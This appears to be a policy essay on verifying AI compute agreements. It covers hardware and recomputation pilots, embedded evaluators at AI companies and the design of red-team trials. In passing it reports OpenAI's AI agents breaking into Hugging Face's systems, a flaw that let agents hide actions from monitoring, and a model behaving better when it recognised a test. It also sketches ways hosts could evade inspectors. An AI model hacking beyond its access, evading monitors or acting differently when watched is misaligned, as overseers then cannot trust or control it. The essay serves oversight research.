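A separate computer in the cluster compares all these signals with the signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is mathematically linked to the one before, so altering an old receipt would break the chain. If the host declared a few hours of light work but the power readings indicated a week of heavy computation, the system should flag the mismatch.

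Lucid uses several overlapping checks so that a cheat who defeats one will not defeat them all. The benefit depends on how independent the checks are. Three independent checks that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together catch about 88% of violations, but if a single trick defeated all three, they would be no better than one. In Lucid, the same board identifies the server and signs its power readings, so those two checks are not fully independent.

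The host institute decides how to attack the system and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Lucid has committed to publishing the results, including negative findings, under rules agreed before testing begins.

This design is strong on paper. It makes sense for the host to direct the attack because, under a real agreement, the host would have physical access to the servers and might have a reason to cheat. In Field Test 34, plant staff with that kind of control got nearly all their laboratory evasions past the inspectors. Agreeing beforehand to publish also makes a failure harder to hide.

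However, a research institute may not be able to attack the system as well as a large state could. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (Milton), the head of Amodo argues that red-teaming this equipment requires nation-state-level cybersecurity experience. If the institute's team fails to defeat the system, a government would still need to consider how much more capable its rival's intelligence service might be.

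Lucid's targets are also less demanding than they appear. They include no detection probability or false alarm rate, so it is unclear how many unauthorised moves the system would have to catch to pass. Another target is to fix every serious vulnerability the testers find. Meeting it would make the system safer, but it would be easiest to meet if the testers found very little.

The 10% error target for estimating computation matters more as clusters grow. Random errors would mostly cancel out over time, but if the estimates were always 10% too low, a host with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 10,000 of them.

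Lucid says the project is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The project cannot check computers that are undeclared or lack its equipment. Lucid also describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved, and considers the hardest parts to be the number of devices and confirming that each one is properly installed.

With only two servers, the pilot cannot rule out a high rate of false alarms. Even if both servers run for all 18 months without one, that is only 36 server-months of data, and the true rate could still be as high as 8% per server per month. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips, or 12,500 such servers, would produce about 1,000 false alarms a month. The actual rate may be far lower.

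### Recomputing a sample of the work

Amodo's pilot in Sheffield tests whether an inspector can confirm that chips ran the declared model during inference. It uses network taps, a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and DiFR, a method for judging whether recomputed answers are close enough to the originals. Amodo appears to be running the pilot on its own cluster, which would make it both builder and host.

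Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a general way to record and commit to a cluster's traffic. Combined with recomputation, it works as follows:

1. Network taps sit on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. They compute a hash of everything that passes.
2. The host keeps the data, but the hashes commit it to that record, since any later change would show.
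3. The inspector chooses a random sample and demands the underlying data. The host sends the data to a separate facility designed to protect its secrets, which checks the data against the hashes.
4. The facility reruns the sampled requests on the declared model.
5. It compares the new answers with the recorded ones and reports any difference that exceeds the agreed tolerance.

One advantage of this method over Lucid's check on the model is that it does not depend on statements from the host's own chips. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (Cankaya), one of the method's developers reports that researchers have mostly agreed on a first version along these lines. It would use devices added outside the chips and a separate checking cluster with tightly limited outgoing connections. The researchers intend it to work between great powers that do not trust each other's chips.

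*AViD Workshop 2026* gives two reasons why a recomputed answer may differ from the original even when the host is honest. Some models send each piece of text through only some of their parts, and the choice of parts can vary between runs. Chips can also get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes these problems, which is good evidence that recomputation can work with a compliant host.

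Even a perfect match would show only that the declared model produced the sampled answers, not that the chips did nothing else. If the declared work used only 70% of a cluster's capacity, the host might use the rest to train a model on data already stored inside, without sending anything past the taps. Amodo is also working on power analysis, which could reveal the extra work, and on memory wipes, which could remove hidden data before monitoring starts.

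The Sheffield pilot also does not test the claim that a training run is following agreed code and data, one of the three that Amodo gives as examples. Participants at the May workshop treated checks on training as a direction for future research.

Amodo assesses progress across the field in a status report called the Verification SitRep. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on the underlying algorithms but much less on turning them into working systems. It rates four areas as not on track:

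- securing the servers that rerun the work;
- reporting the results of verification;
- confirming that the network taps are properly installed;
- physical security and audits.

It also reports that red-teaming of recomputation has not started. These grades fit the history of warhead verification, where devices gave correct results in demonstrations long before anyone had solved authentication. Similarly, even if a tap records its own wire perfectly, someone still has to establish that no other wire bypasses it.

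Milton wants Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to begin the missing red-teaming by reviewing the Sheffield pilot and perhaps trying to disguise training as inference. Such an attempt would test the claim directly, because the testers would know which work was training and could count how often the system missed it. This was only a request when he wrote, around August 2026.

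*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey that David (in Somerville) published on 1 December 2026, says the tools were still not ready for use at the end of the year. David says he is not an expert.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a check that relies more on people than on equipment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

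Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, had already tried a smaller version at OpenAI that summer. The table compares that trial with the main arrangements that followed the pledges.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 21 July to 11 August | Announced 15 October | Announced 16 November, for four months |
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
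| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed models, periods and questions, and approved staff |
| Publication | Broad summary only; OpenAI could remove sensitive information | No company veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence |
| Can evaluators discuss redactions publicly? | No | Yes | Yes |

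The summer pilot found flaws even though OpenAI was a willing host. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Their three weeks of work produced real evidence about the system, but it does not show what share of the vulnerabilities they found, because nobody knows how many there were.

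OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received only the summary. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the fixes, so although outsiders have good evidence that the vulnerabilities existed, they have only the company's word that it fixed them.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the evaluators more freedom. Anthropic employees can share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when the need is strong enough. The evaluators cannot share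 their work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

These terms came out of a negotiation. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Most of Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

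OpenAI chose four organisations for different tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will run two evaluations. It can decide what to investigate in the first, but the scope of the second was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce will check whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are adequate, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

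The fourth firm, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although the firm will also publish findings. Its work therefore seems closer to technical help than to inspection.

Critics say these arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already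 approved.

The criticism is fair for the first phase. Ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to most of their colleagues, and someone who knows about a problem may not be on the approved list. In the 2010 British exercise, a host restricted access without breaking any rules, which left its inspectors with low confidence.

Apollo did obtain some useful protections. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will at least know where the evidence is incomplete. Zvi welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

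The companies chose all these evaluators themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access may still hesitate to offend the company that grants it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that banks do not choose their regulators.

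Legislation could change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on advanced AI. Even under such a law, the Chinese government would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company or regulator. The current arrangements can show what people inside a laboratory can find, but an international agreement would need inspectors whom both sides accept.

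### How AI differs from warheads

A warhead is a single object, and moving it takes vehicles and people. If a host removes plutonium from a container, inspectors can in principle find that some is missing. Copying an AI model, by contrast, leaves the original unchanged. A 2-terabyte model would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the host could then run the copy on computers that the inspectors have never seen.

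Limits on network traffic, such as those Lucid is testing, would make copying harder. If a device held outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, the same copy would take about 19 days, which would give inspectors more time to notice. But Lucid's location check would not help, because it detects when chips move, and here only the work has moved.

A trial on a declared cluster provides more useful evidence for a rule about the largest training runs than for a rule about AI research in general. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips, so a host can move that work only to another large cluster, which it would have to hide or explain. It could move small experiments and much of its inference to many more places.

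AI chips and software also change faster than warheads. A type of warhead can remain in service for decades, so a method that identifies it may stay useful for as long. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and if Lucid finishes on schedule, its results for that chip will arrive around early 2028, more than five years later. Newer chips use different amounts of power for the same calculation, so engineers would have to recalibrate the power estimates. A software update could also change the small, innocent differences between original and recomputed answers, which might make an old tolerance too strict or too loose.

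The summer pilot at OpenAI shows that findings can quickly become outdated. METR and Redwood assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and earlier. OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked, and had changed it by the time they published their summary in October.

Lucid expects some of its products to outlast the equipment, including its job and receipt formats, its descriptions of possible threats and its red-team methods. This is plausible, since a good method for testing a system can still work on a new chip even if the old test results no longer apply.

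Many tests of AI verification are also easier to repeat than tests of warhead inspection. Field Test 34 took four months and four weapons plants to test inspectors on 72 objects. With a single rack, engineers could test verification software on thousands of automatically generated false declarations and repeat the test after every software update. Those runs would give a much better estimate of how often the software misses a given kind of violation. They would reveal little about whether people had installed the equipment correctly or would notice tampering, so slower exercises would still be necessary.

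Unlike a warhead, a model may recognise that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's model showed this awareness about 13% of the time, and that it generally behaved unusually well afterwards. The figure counts only cases where the awareness was visible in the model's answers. When researchers suppressed the internal activity related to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, although it still did at least as well as earlier Claude models. A good result in a behavioural test may therefore overstate how well a model behaves in normal use.

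### Why the builders start small

Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work full time on AI verification, and that the field has spent less than £15 million on technical research for international coordination. He admits to "talking our own book", but if his figures are even roughly right, it would be unreasonable to expect a test on a cluster of 100,000 chips yet.

Starting with a friendly host also makes practical sense. Live work passes through Lucid's equipment, so a fault could disrupt the host's users, and a rival state is unlikely to accept that risk from an untested device on its most valuable cluster. Engineers can find basic faults more cheaply on 16 chips. Amodo describes gradual progress towards more robust and precise systems, which it expects governments to combine with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. Lucid likewise describes the pilot in which its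 system is attacked as one step, and says that if the system fails, others will learn what to fix.

Waiting would also have a drawback. David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres restart for permitted work. On this view, even an imperfect system could make an agreement less disruptive, because governments would no longer have to stop useful work to be sure that forbidden work had stopped.

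The builders have good reason to work in the order they do, but it is less clear that they have chosen the right claims to verify. Milton wants governments to hold joint experiments in 2027 and cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. But the American government had been asking for on-site measurements for years before that experiment. By contrast, Amodo is still asking governments and companies which claims matter most to them, and Lucid describes its three claims as its "current best guess".

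## Designing AI pilots that can produce bad news

Amodo and Lucid Computing both say that verification could check, for example, whether a cluster ran only inference. If a cooperative host ran nothing but inference for months, a pilot testing this claim would produce only clean reports. A hypothetical pilot illustrates how organisers could learn more and the drawbacks they would face.

Suppose two governments are considering a rule that would let certain clusters answer users' requests but not train models. A research institute in one country offers a cluster of 64 chips for 60 days. Inspectors from the other country install network taps and power sensors, and recompute a sample of the recorded work. For each day, the host declares that it ran only inference, and on 30 of the days this declaration is false.

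### Deciding what counts as failure

Before anyone installs equipment, the two governments write down the rule that the trial's result would support. This is hard because inference can be part of training. In one common form of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The attempts are inference, so a host could run them on the declared cluster and adjust the weights elsewhere. FAR.AI's programme for its May meeting, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), raises a similar question about how to account for training in several stages, such as generating artificial data first. If the rule ignores such work, a cluster could pass every inspection while helping to train a forbidden model.

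The governments also need to set a minimum size for a violation. In this pilot it is 10% of the cluster's daily computation, which on a cluster of 100,000 chips would be the work of 10,000 chips. That is a lot to overlook, given that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, would have authorities find and monitor every cluster larger than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. A lower minimum would suit large clusters better, but smaller violations are harder to distinguish from normal variation.

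*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and success criteria before they know the results. Suppose the governments set a pass mark that requires the 95% interval for the detection probability to lie entirely above 70%. In a trial with 30 violations, inspectors must then catch at least 27. A system with a true detection probability of 70% would pass about 1% of the time, but one with a true probability of 90% would fail about 35% of the time. Using 60 violations would cut that failure rate to about 3% but roughly double the cost.

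A team that can quietly repeat a failed test may also pass by luck. A system that catches 80% of violations would pass a single attempt about 12% of the time, but it would pass at least one of three attempts about a third of the time. The governments should therefore announce every attempt before it starts.

They also agree what each result will lead to. If the system passes, a new red team will attack it on a larger cluster. If it fails, the builders will repair it and face new violations, and negotiators will not rely on it in the meantime. Naming the rule and the meaning of failure removes two possible signs that the trial is theatre, but some governments will refuse to commit before they know the result. Others may promise a next step and not take it, as happened with the talks that were supposed to follow the Trilateral Initiative, though critics could at least ask them why.

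### Hiding the violations

A referee who works for neither government runs the test as follows:

1. The referee randomly selects 30 of the 60 days and tells only the red team. The referee also adds a long random number to the schedule and publishes a hash of the result, so that nobody can change the schedule later.
2. On the selected days, the red team runs a disguised training job on the cluster.
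3. Each evening, the inspectors record a verdict of "violation", "no violation" or "insufficient evidence", which they cannot change.
4. After the last day, the referee reveals the schedule and compares it with the verdicts.

The inspectors do not know how many violations to expect, because if they did, they could adjust their later verdicts to reach the right total. The host's escorts do not know the schedule either, because a careless remark could give away an evasion, as a technician's did in Field Test 34.

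*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. In a pilot, the referee should count this verdict as a miss on days with a violation, since inspectors could otherwise improve their score by declining to judge hard cases. On compliant days, the referee should report it separately from false alarms, because the host is burdened but not falsely accused.

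Some compliant days should include innocent surprises, such as a software update or a sudden rise in use. Otherwise inspectors could do well in the trial by flagging anything unusual, which would produce many false alarms at a working data centre.

To choose its methods, the red team could map the routes to a violation and the points where monitoring might reveal each one. Bonin and colleagues describe a version of this approach that a task force of the US Defense Science Board proposed for nuclear monitoring in 2014. Much of the work needs no chips. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invites critics to attack its design on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. In the invented pilot, the red team settles on three methods and uses each ten times:

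- recording training jobs as inference;
- falsifying the power readings;
- training on data that the host stored inside the cluster before the inspectors installed the taps.

Violations on half the days would keep inspectors more alert than they would be in real use. The organisers could spread the 30 violations over 330 days, or about one day in eleven. If inspectors then raised no false alarms on the 300 compliant days, the organisers could conclude that the false alarm rate is probably below 1%. Six-hour reporting periods would shorten the test from 330 days to under three months, but would give inspectors less data for each verdict.

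No list of cheating methods will be complete, however long the test lasts. Brundage and colleagues expect that even the most demanding audits they describe could miss an entirely new way to cheat.

### What the results permit

Suppose the inspectors catch 27 of the 30 violations and wrongly flag one of the 30 compliant days. The estimated detection probability is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 73% to 98%. The estimated false alarm rate is 3%, with an interval from about 0% to 17%. The system has just passed. The organisers could fairly write:

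> On this 64-chip cluster, the system caught 27 of 30 violations and wrongly flagged one of 30 compliant days. The violations used the three methods tested, and each took at least 10% of the day's computation.

They could not write:

> Inspectors can be 90% sure that a country is not secretly training AI models.

That sentence generalizes from one cluster to a whole country and from three methods of cheating to all methods. It also confuses the probability of detecting cheating with the probability that the host is complying. A government that initially saw a 20% chance that the host was cheating would lower its estimate to about 2.5% after a clean report, or to about 7.5% if the true rates were at the pessimistic ends of both intervals.

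Alarms are even easier to misread. In the pilot, 27 of the 28 alarms (96%) were correct, but the share was that high only because the organisers had put violations into half the days. If a real host cheated on 1% of days, about one alarm in five would be correct. A government should therefore treat a single alarm as a reason to look further, not as grounds for an accusation.

The results for each method matter too. Suppose all three misses involved data stored inside the cluster. The inspectors would then have caught that method seven times out of ten, with an interval from about 35% to 93%. A host that knew this would choose that method. The weakness may not be real, because chance alone would put all three misses under one method about 9% of the time. The next round should use that method more often to test whether it is.

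Organisers should also publish a list of what they did not test, which here would include larger clusters, newer chips, smaller violations, other disguises and a host that obstructs inspectors. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly asks evaluators to state the contexts to which their results apply. This matters because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have findings lapse when the conditions behind them change, which for this pilot could mean new chips or a major software update.

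The statement takes almost no effort to write. But journalists and ministers may repeat the 90% figure without its limits, so both should be in the same sentence.

### Protecting secrets

The institute's users send it private requests, and a company hosting the pilot might have secret model weights. The organisers can avoid exposing either by running an openly available model on artificial requests. But artificial requests are probably more regular than real ones, which would make hidden training easier to spot and false alarms rarer.

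One compromise is to use real work on some compliant days and let only the verdict leave the site. This would test whether ordinary traffic sets off false alarms. It would not show whether the system can find a violation within that traffic, unless the red team also cheated while real work was running, which could disrupt the institute's users.

Restricting the output to verdicts protects the host well. Sixty verdicts, each with three possible values, can carry at most 95 bits, about as much as 12 characters of text. As with an information barrier, the host would still have to check the equipment itself, and engineers could not see why the system made a mistake. The engineers could therefore keep the full data from days with artificial requests and only the verdicts from days with real ones.

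The inspectors also have secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. In the pilot, the builders could publish the design of the sensors, while the referee kept the schedule and disguises secret until the end. The inspectors could also change their tolerances after the pilot so that the host could not reuse what it had learned. They would then need another test, because the 90% result would apply only to the old tolerances.

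After the pilot, a detailed account of the three misses would help engineers repair the system, but it would also show others how to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders. The organisers could publish the error rates at once and withhold the details until the builders had repaired the flaw or a fixed date arrived. Without the fixed date, builders who never repaired the flaw could keep it secret indefinitely. But if nobody knew how to repair it by then, publishing the details would give violators a working method.

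### Realism, secrecy and publication

These measures can conflict. Testing on real work is more informative but exposes more secrets, and organisers may not find a host for a harsh test with published results.

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows that fear of losing access to developers can influence even independent evaluators. METR and Redwood Research investigated after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two organisations edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced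 how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

In the invented pilot, a missed violation would embarrass the equipment's builders more than the host, so a host should be easier to find than for an investigation of a company's own mistakes. The builders, and any government eager to announce a working system, have the strongest reasons to soften a bad result, so the report should not need approval from either.

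The table compares some ways to settle these conflicts.

| Arrangement | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed full report with a public summary | Specialists on both sides can study the failures | The public has to trust whoever confirms that the summary is fair |
| Full report released on a fixed date | Nobody can hide a failure permanently | The report may reveal flaws that nobody has repaired |
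| Roles that alternate between the parties | Each side experiences the demands it makes of the other | The test costs more, and the two sides may go easy on each other |
| Neutral site | Neither side exposes its own data centre | Inspectors do not practise at the sort of site they would really visit |

Evaluators of AI companies already use versions of the sealed report. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states publicly that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends the same kind of disclosure, with the developer having a narrow right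 to redact sensitive information and the evaluator keeping editorial control.

A sealed report offers less protection in a pilot between rival states, because both governments, including the one more likely to exploit the flaw, would receive the full version. Sealing the report would keep the details from other countries and private groups, but only fixing the flaw would protect the two governments from each other.

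If the two countries swapped roles halfway through, each would host for 30 days, with 15 violations. Even if inspectors caught 13 of the 15 at one site, the confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 60% to 98%, too wide to conclude much about that site alone. Alternation therefore works best when the organisers can run a full test in each country. The referee could reduce the temptation to be lenient by using the same outside red team in both countries.

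A reasonable compromise is to publish the main numbers immediately and seal the details until a set date. Before the pilot starts, the governments would have to specify which numbers they will publish, including the results for each method and the count of inconclusive days. Otherwise, they could omit the results for a method that defeated the inspectors.

### Who can play the cheat

The host's own staff know the cluster best, which makes them useful attackers. But a state that hopes to sign the agreement may not want its team to succeed, and a state thinking of cheating later will hold back its best methods. In both cases, the measured detection probability would be too high.

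An outside red team avoids some of this but needs money and access. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Four engineers at $500,000 a year would cost $1 million for six months. The 64 chips would cost about $184,000 for 60 days, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Most of the cost of a demanding pilot would therefore probably be staff.

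A red team paid by the host may hold back in the hope of getting more work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing can become "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. They suggest that the money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy, but they find little evidence about which would work best. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which the leading companies would contribute. Under this plan, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start the fund, so companies would still influence it collectively even if none of them paid its own assessor.

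Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it chose as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. These ties would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a favourable report reflected good practices at Anthropic or Accenture's wish to keep a customer, though they do not show that Accenture will be lenient.

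Controlling access to a model can influence an evaluation as much as funding it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who may examine their models, and researchers who probe them risk losing access or facing legal threats.

In the invented pilot, the host can safely pay its share if it deposits the money with the referee before the test and cannot choose or dismiss the red team. The contract would also protect the team from legal action for attacks within the agreed limits. The referee could pay the team a bonus for each violation that the inspectors miss. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should not depend on the results. That is right for someone who gives an opinion, but someone else counts a red team's results, so a bonus would reward effort more than bias. The minimum size for violations would stop the team from earning bonuses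 for trivial ones.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Many people with the right skills have strong views about slowing AI development, and some may want a verification system to look ready. Including sceptics of verification in the red team would help, since they would be motivated to break the system.

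Skilled attackers are the hardest part of a pilot to supply. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit and think the highest may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China. At that level, several teams with no shared dependencies would check the same company, and red teams would attack the verification equipment. In January 2026 the group considered this infeasible, but thought it possible by late 2027 with enough investment. They roughly estimated that it would cost several million dollars a year. Intelligence agencies probably have the most suitable attackers, but would be reluctant to reveal their best techniques to a rival's inspectors.

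The governments could publish the results of an outside team, while each also has a secret internal team attack a copy of the equipment. Each government would then know more about the system's weaknesses than it told the other. That would make the pilot less valuable as shared evidence, but it would help each government decide whether to rely on the system.

### Compute outside the pilot

Even a perfect score would provide no evidence about computers that the host has not declared. Cankaya and colleagues similarly define the operator's task as proving that no undeclared work ran on a particular cluster. The share of chips that a state has declared is not a reliable estimate of coverage. If a state declared 95% of its chips and the other 5% were enough for a forbidden training run, it would do the run on the undeclared chips, and coverage for that violation would be close to zero.

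The hidden chips might not need to be in one place. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training between distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, small sites would matter as well as large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics chips could also be used for violations.

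Governments would have to look for undeclared compute by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes tracing chips through their suppliers, interviewing people who build and maintain data centres, and having inspectors accompany large shipments. It also proposes investigating sites with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose normal demand could hide a cluster. Brundage and colleagues propose rewarding whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power.

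These methods complement inspections because they provide different information. Satellite images and electricity records can suggest that a building contains many chips, but Harack and colleagues point out that states cannot reliably learn from outside what another state's chips are computing. To learn that, someone would still have to enter the building or monitor it from inside.

A government could test some of these methods at home. One agency could remove the records of 1,000 chips from a national register, or set up a cluster in an unlikely building, and challenge another agency to find the chips or the cluster. This would give a rough idea of which traces investigators notice. It would probably overstate their chances of success abroad, where they could not demand company records or interview workers freely.

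Even if investigators found a suspicious site, their government might not want to accuse the other side. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. Such a trigger would produce false alarms. If it covered 2,000 large electricity users and wrongly flagged 1% a year, inspectors would have to visit 20 innocent sites a year, and some of those might be military bases.
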